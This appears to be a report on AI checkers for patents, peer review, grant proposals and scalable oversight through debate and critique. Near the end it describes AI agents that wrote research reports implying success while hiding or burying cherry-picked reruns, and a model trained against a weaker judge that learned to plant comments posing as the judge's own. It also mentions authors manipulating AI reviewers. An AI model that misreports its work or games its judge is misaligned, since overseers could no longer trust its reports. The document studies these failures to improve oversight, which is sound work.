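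Among these tests, only PatRe touches on enablement, and it lacks the text needed to judge enablement. None measures operability, meaning whether the invention can do what the applicant promises.

### AI tools inside patent offices

Patent offices mainly use AI to search for earlier inventions. USPTO examiners can ask their search system for documents similar to an application. In October 2025, the office began a pilot in which applicants could pay for an automated search before examination. The software read the application and listed up to ten relevant documents. The EPO uses AI to help classify and search applications, and has a chatbot that answers questions about European patent law from official texts.

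Tools that search earlier patents and applications could indirectly help with an impossible invention by finding a similar machine. If an earlier patent describes the same machine, the tool will correctly report that the new one is not original. But a search is a poor way to judge whether a machine is physically possible, because it may find nothing against an impossible machine that is new.

A physical check would need different software. The software would have to calculate the limit and report whether the impossible figure appears in the patent claims or only in the description, because the legal consequences differ.

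### Building a test from past refusals

No published test seems to use real applications that a patent office refused as inoperable. Researchers could build one from the records the USPTO publishes for many applications, which include the examiner's reasons and the applicant's replies. They could collect refusals that cite a physical law, add granted patents for similar machines, and ask models to identify the impossible ones.

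But the labels would mislead anyone who took them at face value. An office refuses an invention because a skilled person would not believe in it at the time, which is a different matter from physical impossibility. An older legal analysis by USPTO lists perpetual motion together with a flying machine that flaps its wings and a method of restoring hair growth. Small drones with flapping wings now exist, and so do drugs that restore hair. (The particular inventions on the list may still not have worked, of course.)

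New Zealand's patent office, IPONZ, similarly gives perpetual motion and "cold fusion" as examples of inventions that contravene well-established laws of nature. Fusing hydrogen releases energy, so the energy balance does not rule out cold fusion. But atomic nuclei repel each other, and physicists know of no way to overcome this in the simple devices that inventors describe. Under the definitions used for the materials claims, such a device is infeasible, while perpetual motion is impossible.

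Granted patents are equally unreliable as examples of sound inventions. The magnetic generator has a patent, so a test that treated granted patents as sound would record a false alarm when a model correctly flagged the generator.

Changes during examination would cause further labeling errors. An applicant can overcome an objection by deleting "greater than the energy input" from a patent claim, which changes the label from refused to granted even though the machine is the same. Other inventors give up after the first rejection, so their records contain no final decision. Some refusals that seem to be based on physics may have been issued because the application did not explain how to build the invention.

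Models might also succeed by recognising a writing style. Many applications for perpetual motion machines contain phrases such as "free energy" or attack established physics, as Newman's did. A model could flag these without checking the physics, but miss a conventionally written application for a generator whose claimed efficiency exceeds the Carnot limit by 20%.

Flawed twins would help with this problem. Researchers could take a refused application, have physicists identify the physical law the invention breaks, and write a second version with the smallest change that makes the machine possible. For Newman's device, the second version would state an output lower than the input. A model that flagged both versions would be reacting to the style. Researchers could also check the model's reasons against the physicists' explanation, which they could not do with only a label of "refused".

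A test also needs enough sound applications to show that false alarms are rare. If a checker's false-alarm rate is f, its chance of raising no false alarms in n sound applications is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, researchers would need to see no false alarms in about 3/f applications, or about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. With PatRe's 480 patents, they could show only that the rate is below about 0.6%. At that rate, almost 3,000 inventors could still be wrongly told in a year like 2025 that their machines are impossible.

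## AI reviewers at conferences, journals and funding agencies

Some scientific conferences and journals have gone further than patent offices and tried using AI to review whole submissions. Authors and editors often like the AI reviews, and in some studies they preferred them to reviews by human experts. But most of these studies measured how good the reviews seemed to readers. Few measured whether the reviews caught false claims, and none tested physically impossible ones.

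### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. Each paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

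The system first converted each paper to plain text, because the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined the paper's main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run Python code when checking experiments and correctness, and search the web when judging significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported statements, and revised it. A second model flagged reviews for possible problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the flagged reviews. All the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

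A sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations had no confirmed cases of invented references. The only confirmed mistake was a real paper listed under the wrong conference.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, with answers on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, for accurately identifying technical errors. However, they thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points) and overemphasized minor issues more (by 0.38 points).

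These ratings are opinions about how well the reviews detected errors, since nobody had a list of the errors in the papers. The comparison may also favour the AI reviews. Human reviewers score the papers, and an author may resent a review that came with a low score. Authors filled in about two thirds of the questionnaires on human reviews, but under a third of those on AI reviews.

About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper, which matters because correctly flagging a false central claim has no effect unless someone acts on it.

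### What the AAAI system caught

Biswas and colleagues did measure detection, but in a separate test. They had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, then compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted error:

| Where the error was | Errors planted | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system |
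|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Experiments | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The correctness row is the most relevant to impossible claims. Its 76.4% recall is close to the best scores in the other tests on full papers but, like many of those scores, it has no matching false-alarm rate. The papers were about AI, with a third of them on game theory and economics, so the system rarely had to apply a law of physics.

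The significance row shows that the system can find an error and then leave it out of the final review. The stage devoted to significance found 82 of the 154 errors, but only 69 appeared in the final review, so the authors and committee would never have seen at least 13 of the problems found. An organiser who wants flags for impossible claims could list them separately, so that they aren't left out of a general review for lack of space.

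### Claude against paid experts

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI with unusually good human reviewers. The 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve drafts before submitting them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their human review high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

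OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI review with each of the 134 human ones. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won 132 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The AI reviews also ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in every area that King and Worthington examined, including methods, weaknesses and use of sources.

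A model might prefer text written by another model. To test this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) points out that they also kept it among reviews of similar length. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. That is reassuring, but the editors judged only ten pairs and had not read the manuscripts.

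GPT-5.5 also based its first rankings on the reviews alone. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that when GPT-5.5 was later given the full manuscripts as well, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. A judge with the manuscript can check whether a criticism is fair, but it can penalise a review for missing an error only if it finds that error itself. In Nguyen's test, GPT-5.5 with a single prompt had found only about 60% of the planted errors.

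King and Worthington came closer to measuring accuracy when they checked individual statements in the reviews against the manuscripts. They counted 57 wrong assessments out of 1,039 in the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 out of 956 in the human ones (15.9%), so the AI reviews' error rate was about a third of the human reviews' rate.

This check works better for misreadings than for mistakes in physics, because a statement counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. If a reviewer wrongly applied Carnot's formula to a fuel cell and called the cell's efficiency impossible, the manuscript might contain nothing that contradicts the reviewer, and the false alarm would not be counted. The check also doesn't measure recall, because a review that ignored an impossible claim could still be accurate in everything it mentioned.

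*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other objections. Critics had noticed that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model had produced the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. Erz still believes that models are excellent reviewers, and he has one review his own drafts before any colleague sees them. These objections do more to weaken the claim that AI is better at reviewing in general than the claim that authors find its reviews useful.

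King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or better decisions about what to publish. Turner therefore sees the result as evidence about helping authors and would leave publication decisions to an accountable editor.

### Two journal comparisons that disagree

In a comparison of reviews for 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

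Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, got mostly the opposite result with 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, 20 accepted and 20 rejected. They generated reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and edited all the reviews by hand to hide who had written them. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14, and the human ones 11.4. The article reports that AI was clearly better on five qualities, but its table also shows a significant difference on a sixth, how well the reviewer understood the manuscript, which leaves politeness as the only quality with no clear difference.

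The two studies used different measures and probably different models, which helps explain their disagreement. A review can be focused, balanced and precise and still raise fewer points than a human reviewer would. Neither result measures the share of false claims that the AI reviewers caught.

The cardiology study also compared reviewers' recommendations with the journal's decisions. The AI reviews matched the decision for 27 of the 40 manuscripts, and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 manuscripts without a tie. The difference could easily be due to chance. The human reviewers also had an advantage, since the editors had read their reviews before deciding.

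Agreement with an editor's decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer's ability to detect errors, because a reviewer could match every decision without recognising a false claim. Journals reject sound papers for being unoriginal or unimportant, and all 40 manuscripts eventually appeared in print, including the 20 rejected ones.

The two studies also don't settle how lenient AI reviewers are. In the cardiology study, AI recommended rejection in 41% of its reviews, slightly more often than the human reviewers did. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, human reviewers initially rejected 73% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. A journal that screened submissions with such a reviewer would let nearly all of them through, even if the reviewer's comments were helpful.

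Judging each comment separately gets closer to what an office needs. Carnegie Mellon University offers a review tool and a test in which expert scientists assessed every item in the reviews of 78 papers. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the highest-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. Carnegie Mellon's tool had a precision of 95.5% and made 4.7 comments per paper, while OpenAIReview had a precision of 57.6% and made 18.6. That works out to about 4.5 good comments per paper for Carnegie Mellon's tool and 10.7 for OpenAIReview. A busy editor might prefer the former, but someone looking for one impossible number might accept the extra reading that OpenAIReview requires.

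### Proposals without results

Unlike a journal referee, a grant reviewer has no results to check. The reviewer mainly judges whether the plan could work and whether it would answer its research question.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the second part of this. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers give each paper a separate score for soundness. They kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed, labelled those with an average of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as weak, and left out those in between. A model then turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and the planned experiments without the results. Another model split each proposal into small statements and checked them against the original paper. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

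Twelve models judged the proposals with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict prompt told the model to call a proposal weak unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. If rejecting a weak proposal counts as a correct flag, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | Weak proposals rejected, standard | Sound proposals rejected, standard | Weak proposals rejected, strict | Sound proposals rejected, strict |
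|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 25.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 5.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 2.8% | 72.2% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 3.9% | 89.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 1.1% | 87.1% | 75.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0% | 8.2% | 80.1% | 63.8% |

With the standard prompt, the average model approved 74% of the weak proposals. The strict prompt made models reject more proposals but did not make them better at telling weak ones from sound ones. A reviewer that guesses at random rejects both kinds equally often, so the gap between the two rejection rates is a simple measure of skill. For the average model, the gap was about 18 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one.

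Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and 300 of them are weak. With the standard prompt, the average model would reject 78 weak proposals and 57 sound ones. With the strict prompt, it would reject 240 weak ones but also 447 sound ones.

Ho and colleagues also tried rules that ignore a proposal's content. A rule based only on length rejected 58.5% of the weak proposals and 36.7% of the sound ones. This gap of nearly 22 points was slightly larger than the average model's. The best models, GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt and Opus 4.6 with the strict one, had gaps of about 39 points. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

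One weakness of the labels is that the ICLR reviewers had seen the results, so a plan that looks sensible may have received a low score because its experiments went badly. Twelve machine-learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered weak, almost the same share as with the original labels for that group.

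A system that looked up related papers before scoring each proposal still approved about two thirds of the weak ones at its strictest setting. Memorization of the published papers doesn't seem to explain the high approval rates, because the rate for weak proposals was slightly higher on 2026 submissions, which were too recent to be in the tested models' training data.

### Why models approved weak plans

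The models' judgements did depend on the proposals' content. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments could no longer test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It could evidently detect an obvious mismatch, but it missed the subtler flaws that real researchers leave in their plans.

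Some of the written assessments suggest a reason. One proposal was for speech software that would learn from sound and video together but need only one of them in use. The software was supposed to use less computing power than software that always needs both, but the plan did not include measuring computing power. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the proposal as sound. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the planned experiments might already cover this measurement implicitly.

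Ho and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to familiar strengths, such as well-known datasets and well-chosen comparisons, and too little to gaps they have already identified. A model may also take "sound" to mean only that a proposal has no fundamental flaw. Both hypotheses are based on a few examples, but they fit the engineering results, in which Opus 5 often accepted designs it had labeled impossible, and the materials tests, in which descriptions of experiments made most models less accurate.

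Reviewers shouldn't weigh a physically impossible claim against a proposal's strengths. Good comparisons and a realistic budget can't make up for a generator that would have to exceed the Carnot limit. A funder would do better to ask about physical limits as a separate question, and to treat one confirmed violation as enough to reject the proposal.

*SoundnessBench* can't show how well that would work. Every proposal in it comes from a paper whose authors had already run the experiments, so probably none of them is physically impossible. It also covers only machine learning. DARPA's *SciFy* programme does assess whether a goal is achievable, but it uses individual claims rather than whole proposals.

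### What funding agencies allow

Several large public funders have restricted how their reviewers may use AI. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) told reviewers in December 2023 not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder in the UK, told assessors in September 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments. The European Research Council requires its reviewers to keep proposals confidential and to do the evaluation themselves. Its governing body said in December 2023 that applicants who use AI remain fully responsible for what they submit.

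Confidentiality is a major reason for these rules, because proposals contain unpublished ideas. An agency could avoid much of the risk of a leak by running a model on its own computers, and the NSF rule does not rule out approved tools. The NIH rule is broader. It would bar a reviewer from asking a chatbot whether a proposed device broke a physical limit, even if the chatbot kept no record, though the reviewer could do the same calculation by hand.

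Some funders are receiving far more applications. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships drew 17,058 applications in 2025, 65% more than the year before. AI makes applications easier to write, but tighter research budgets elsewhere could also explain part of the rise. The NIH decided in 2025 to accept no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, after at least one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not treat applications written largely by AI as the applicants' own ideas.

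Private funders have more freedom to experiment. Since 2021, the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has tried using language models to pick out biomedical proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and human experts check the models' choices. This could save reviewers time, but predicting what a panel will like is a different task from finding false claims. If a panel tends to miss a certain kind of impossible claim, a model that predicts the panel's decisions well will miss it too.

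### Persuasive and fabricated papers

The studies above mostly used papers by authors who were not trying to deceive an AI reviewer. That will change if AI reviews start to affect careers and funding. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, July 2026) reported that such tools can be misled. King and Worthington also list vulnerability to manipulation among the known problems with AI reviewers. The AAAI organisers kept their exact prompts secret to prevent manipulation, and some of their survey respondents feared that authors would start writing for the AI instead of for good science.

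Keeping the review prompt secret prevents authors from using it to check their papers before submission. King and Worthington propose that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their papers, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. This should remove many honest mistakes before an editor sees them, but it would also let a dishonest author keep revising until the review contained no objections. In the version Turner describes, the editor therefore gets a second AI review from a private prompt and calls in human reviewers for hard cases.

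Even the private prompt would offer limited protection if the author had used the same model to review the document before submitting it, because the author would already have removed the errors that model easily notices. Using another company's model as the reviewer would help somewhat, though models tend to miss many of the same errors.

A calculation is harder to influence with good writing, because the program can be given only the temperatures and claimed efficiency of the inventor's generator, without the arguments. But the program can't check whether those numbers are true. If an applicant invented a cooling temperature of −60 °C, the claimed 40% efficiency would become physically allowed, and no formula could show that the temperature was false. Somebody would have to ask how the generator is cooled to that temperature, or test it.

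## What this means for supervising expert work by AI

Suppose an AI system designs a small nuclear reactor, and the manager who has to approve the design isn't a nuclear engineer. Specialists could check all of it, but that might take more time than the AI saved. So the manager asks a second AI to check the design, and then has to decide how much to trust its answer.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker system can be a person without the right training or an older AI model.

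AI systems already produce work that needs this kind of supervision. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models nevertheless wrote reports that implied success.

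Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the new method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which undercuts the value of delegating it.

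Checking these reports against physical limits would not have exposed them, because a slightly better training method is possible. The supervisor needed the records of the runs to expose them.

### Why an impossible claim is easier to supervise

Suppose the reactor's coolant comes out at 320 °C and the plant releases its waste heat at 30 °C. The manager can use Carnot's formula to calculate the maximum efficiency in a minute. It is 1 − 303/593, or about 49%. If the AI's design depends on turning 55% of the reactor's heat into electricity, it cannot work, however good the fuel and pumps are.

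Confirming that a reactor would work is far harder, because every part has to be sound. If a design contains 200 statements and one of them is fatally wrong, a manager who checks ten at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. If a second AI points to the flawed statement, the manager has to check only that one.

Debate between AI models, one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, relies on a similar asymmetry. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) explains the key hypothesis that, in many fields, finding a flaw in a false statement may be easier than directly verifying a true one. This would give an honest debater an advantage over a dishonest one.

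A manager can check a critic's objection more easily when the disputed claim is impossible than when it is infeasible. The refutation of an impossible claim can be short, and the manager doesn't have to rely on the critic's reputation. But if a critic says that a new alloy would probably crack, that judgment rests on a metallurgist's experience, which the manager can't check by calculation.

### What the supervisor still has to trust

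The AI that designed the reactor might reply that its 55% includes heat piped to nearby homes. Carnot's formula limits only the share of heat that becomes work, so the figure could be correct. The manager did the arithmetic properly but can't tell from it whether the formula applies.

A manager could settle this case simply by asking how many megawatts of heat the plant uses and how many megawatts of electricity it produces from that heat. Other disputes require theory. Most of the verdicts in Yang and Wang's beam problems depend on which of two cross-sections governs at the middle support, and a manager would have to know which one does.

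Questioning the AI does not fully solve the problem either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a model's answers can steer what the person asks next, so a guarantee has to hold for every way the conversation might go. It also cites experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which people made many of their errors because a single AI adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

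The manager also has to interpret silence. If the chance that a piece of work is flawed was p before the check, and the checker has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the chance after no flag is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Dong's auditor had 30% recall and a 16% false-alarm rate over eight readings of general-purpose code. If a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a program is defective, a clean result from this auditor lowers that chance only to 17%. A clean result from a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would lower it to under 3%. The manager therefore needs to know a checker's recall on similar work before relying on a clean result.

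*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents in economic theory, makes the same point about proofs. If a verifier fails to refute a claim, the claim has survived only the attempts the verifier made. Some of the project's numerical checks used a single set of random numbers, so they would have missed an error that appeared only with other numbers.

The lack of a flag is even less informative when the flaw is a missing step. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that AI judges passed 78% to 99% of worked solutions from which researchers had deleted a required calculation. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3%. The researchers asked the judges only whether the answer followed, so passing a solution was defensible when a reader could work out the missing step. A manager who wants a complete derivation should ask the checker explicitly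 whether every step is there.

### Critiques, debate and weaker judges

In the simplest proposal, a model writes a critique to help a person judge the work. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws. But a reader can check a summary against the original text, while someone reviewing a reactor design has no original to check it against.

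In debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 non-experts. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, so initial scores were low by design.

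Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Guessing would also give 50%, and 57.6% is too low to rely on for a decision like approving a reactor. When the researchers combined individual answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was fairly informative after a debate. Across two of the experiments, judgments made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

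One pair of statements was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or only supported exploratory research. Readers have to judge a claim like that from the arguments, since there is nothing to calculate. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well a non-expert would follow a dispute over the Carnot limit.

Weaker AI judges did not benefit reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

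Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used tasks that a judge can check: programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic, which was the same model in another role, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score combines precision and recall, averaged over correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how much the critic changed it:

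| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Author solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

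In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash is the most encouraging case for a non-expert supervisor, because it could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs improved, since it was larger in the second pair than in the first. Elasky and colleagues found that for a pair to improve, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the criticism. In the two pairs without a gain, judges checked far less of the work once they had a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This explanation rests on only five pairs, so it is a hypothesis with some support. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a supervisor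 could start with one critique and put the remaining effort into verifying it.

### FindTheFlaws and the reason for a rejection

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, and most oversight experiments would count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws partly to distinguish such cases from those where the judge identifies the actual error. Its five collections of long solutions cover medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, and the constructed language Lojban. Some solutions are correct and others flawed, with expert checks or descriptions of the errors.

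The collection closest to the reactor manager's problem has 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer to each. Experts, most with PhDs, then revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler, aiming to fool a non-expert who could search the internet and use a calculator. Another 95 problems, from fields such as physics and electrical engineering, contain errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers reviewed by hand.

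Five models from late 2024 and early 2025 were tested on judging whether each solution was flawed and locating the error. On the graduate-level questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at judging whether a solution was flawed, but clearly worse at locating the error. Current models would probably do better at both, but a manager should still ask for the specific error, because they can't check a verdict of "flawed" without knowing what the supposed error is.

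A single clinician also struggled with the medical collection, which consists mostly of questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The clinician classified 57.7% of the solutions correctly and identified the expected error in 34.4% of the flawed ones. Nearly all the models scored higher than the clinician on both measures.

Programmers had the most difficulty finding errors in explanations that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. They identified the expected error in only 26% of these, compared with 60% when the verdict was also wrong. Ambiguity may explain some of this difficulty, since the experts often disagreed with each other. Flags for impossible claims could also be right for the wrong reason. If a checker correctly calls a machine impossible but cites the wrong law, the inventor can refute the reason and convince the manager that the machine works.

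### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose the author model and the checker each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 10% of the author's errors. If both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the share it misses is

e + ρ(1 − e)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges on tests of predicting which answer people prefer. If that correlation held for technical questions, the checker would miss 29% of the author's errors.

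Models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes on science questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave four models from different developers the same problems. All four gave the same wrong answer on about six of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 60 competition mathematics problems. The majority answer was right on only 37% of the science questions, so the rate of shared errors may not apply to stronger models.

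Models are particularly poor at judging their own work. In one of Liu's tests, a model that scored its own candidate answers picked a correct one for 30% of competition problems, while a vote among different models picked one for 57%. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checking answers to questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even though the answers didn't show which model had written them.

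Dong tested auditing on scientific code. With the prompt that focused on a single step, a model from another company flagged 72.8% of the defective programs, while the model that wrote the programs flagged about 26%. The model that wrote them also had a lower false alarm rate, 18% against 36%, so some of the gap reflects how readily each model flags any program, defective or not. The two models also differed in ability and settings.

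The evidence is less clear on how much a supervisor gains by choosing another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The two papers used different tests, which may explain the conflict.

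Discussion between models can make a shared error worse. In Carro's experiments, when panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, copies in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues had assigned the models true or false beliefs beforehand, so disagreements that arise naturally might turn out differently.

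Nobody seems to have measured how often an author and a checker choose the same wrong physical limit. In Yang and Wang's main test, three models accepted 74 impossible beam designs, and in 21 of those replies they used the stronger cross-section at the middle support. A checker that made the same substitution would have confirmed those 21 answers.

### When software reads only the verdict

A checker can find a flaw and still report the work as acceptable. The two Opus models did this when they stated that a beam was overloaded but marked the problem "solved". Software that reads only the status then forwards the flawed design.

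Dong's experiments show that a verdict can leave out much of what a model reports. His auditing system has the model grade each finding as either a blocker or advice, and his main measure counts only blockers. In eight readings of general-purpose code, one strong model raised a blocker on 3.6% of the defective programs but reported some kind of finding on 59.1%.

Counting those extra findings also raised the share of correct programs flagged from 3.3%, when only blockers counted, to 34%. An organisation that had a person check every reservation would catch most of the errors that blockers alone missed, but would also review a third of the correct programs. That might be reasonable for a reactor but not for every routine script.

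Supervision can take less work when a claim can be checked against a physical limit. The model checking the document could report the claimed value, the limit and the limit's assumptions as separate entries, and ordinary software could compare the two numbers regardless of the status the model assigned. This would catch a reply that gives a collapse load below the stated load but is still marked "solved". It would not catch cases where the model never calculated the limit or calculated it for the wrong beam.

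People who read only a summary take the same risk. Fable 5's report mentioned its reruns, but a busy manager could easily have missed the remark.

### When training rewards the author for passing

Errors get harder to catch as the model writing the answers gets better, even if it wasn't trained against the checker. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check school mathematics answers from Qwen models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. On harder problems, the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a mid-sized model's wrong answers. But it also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

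Rajput and colleagues then trained a Qwen model on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. The Qwen model got worse, and the true error rate of the answers that reached users ranged from 14% to 32%, while GPT-4o-mini's estimate of that rate stayed at about 3%. A supervisor who watched only the estimate would have seen nothing wrong. The remedy is to test the checker regularly on problems whose answers come from a source other than the checker.

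That model had not learned to fool its checker. The best evidence that a model can learn to do so is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

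The author model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to write comments that posed as the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed, which often earned a high reward even though its answer was wrong. Training models to flag impossible claims could also teach them to make false objections, because a weak judge may reward an objection without checking it.

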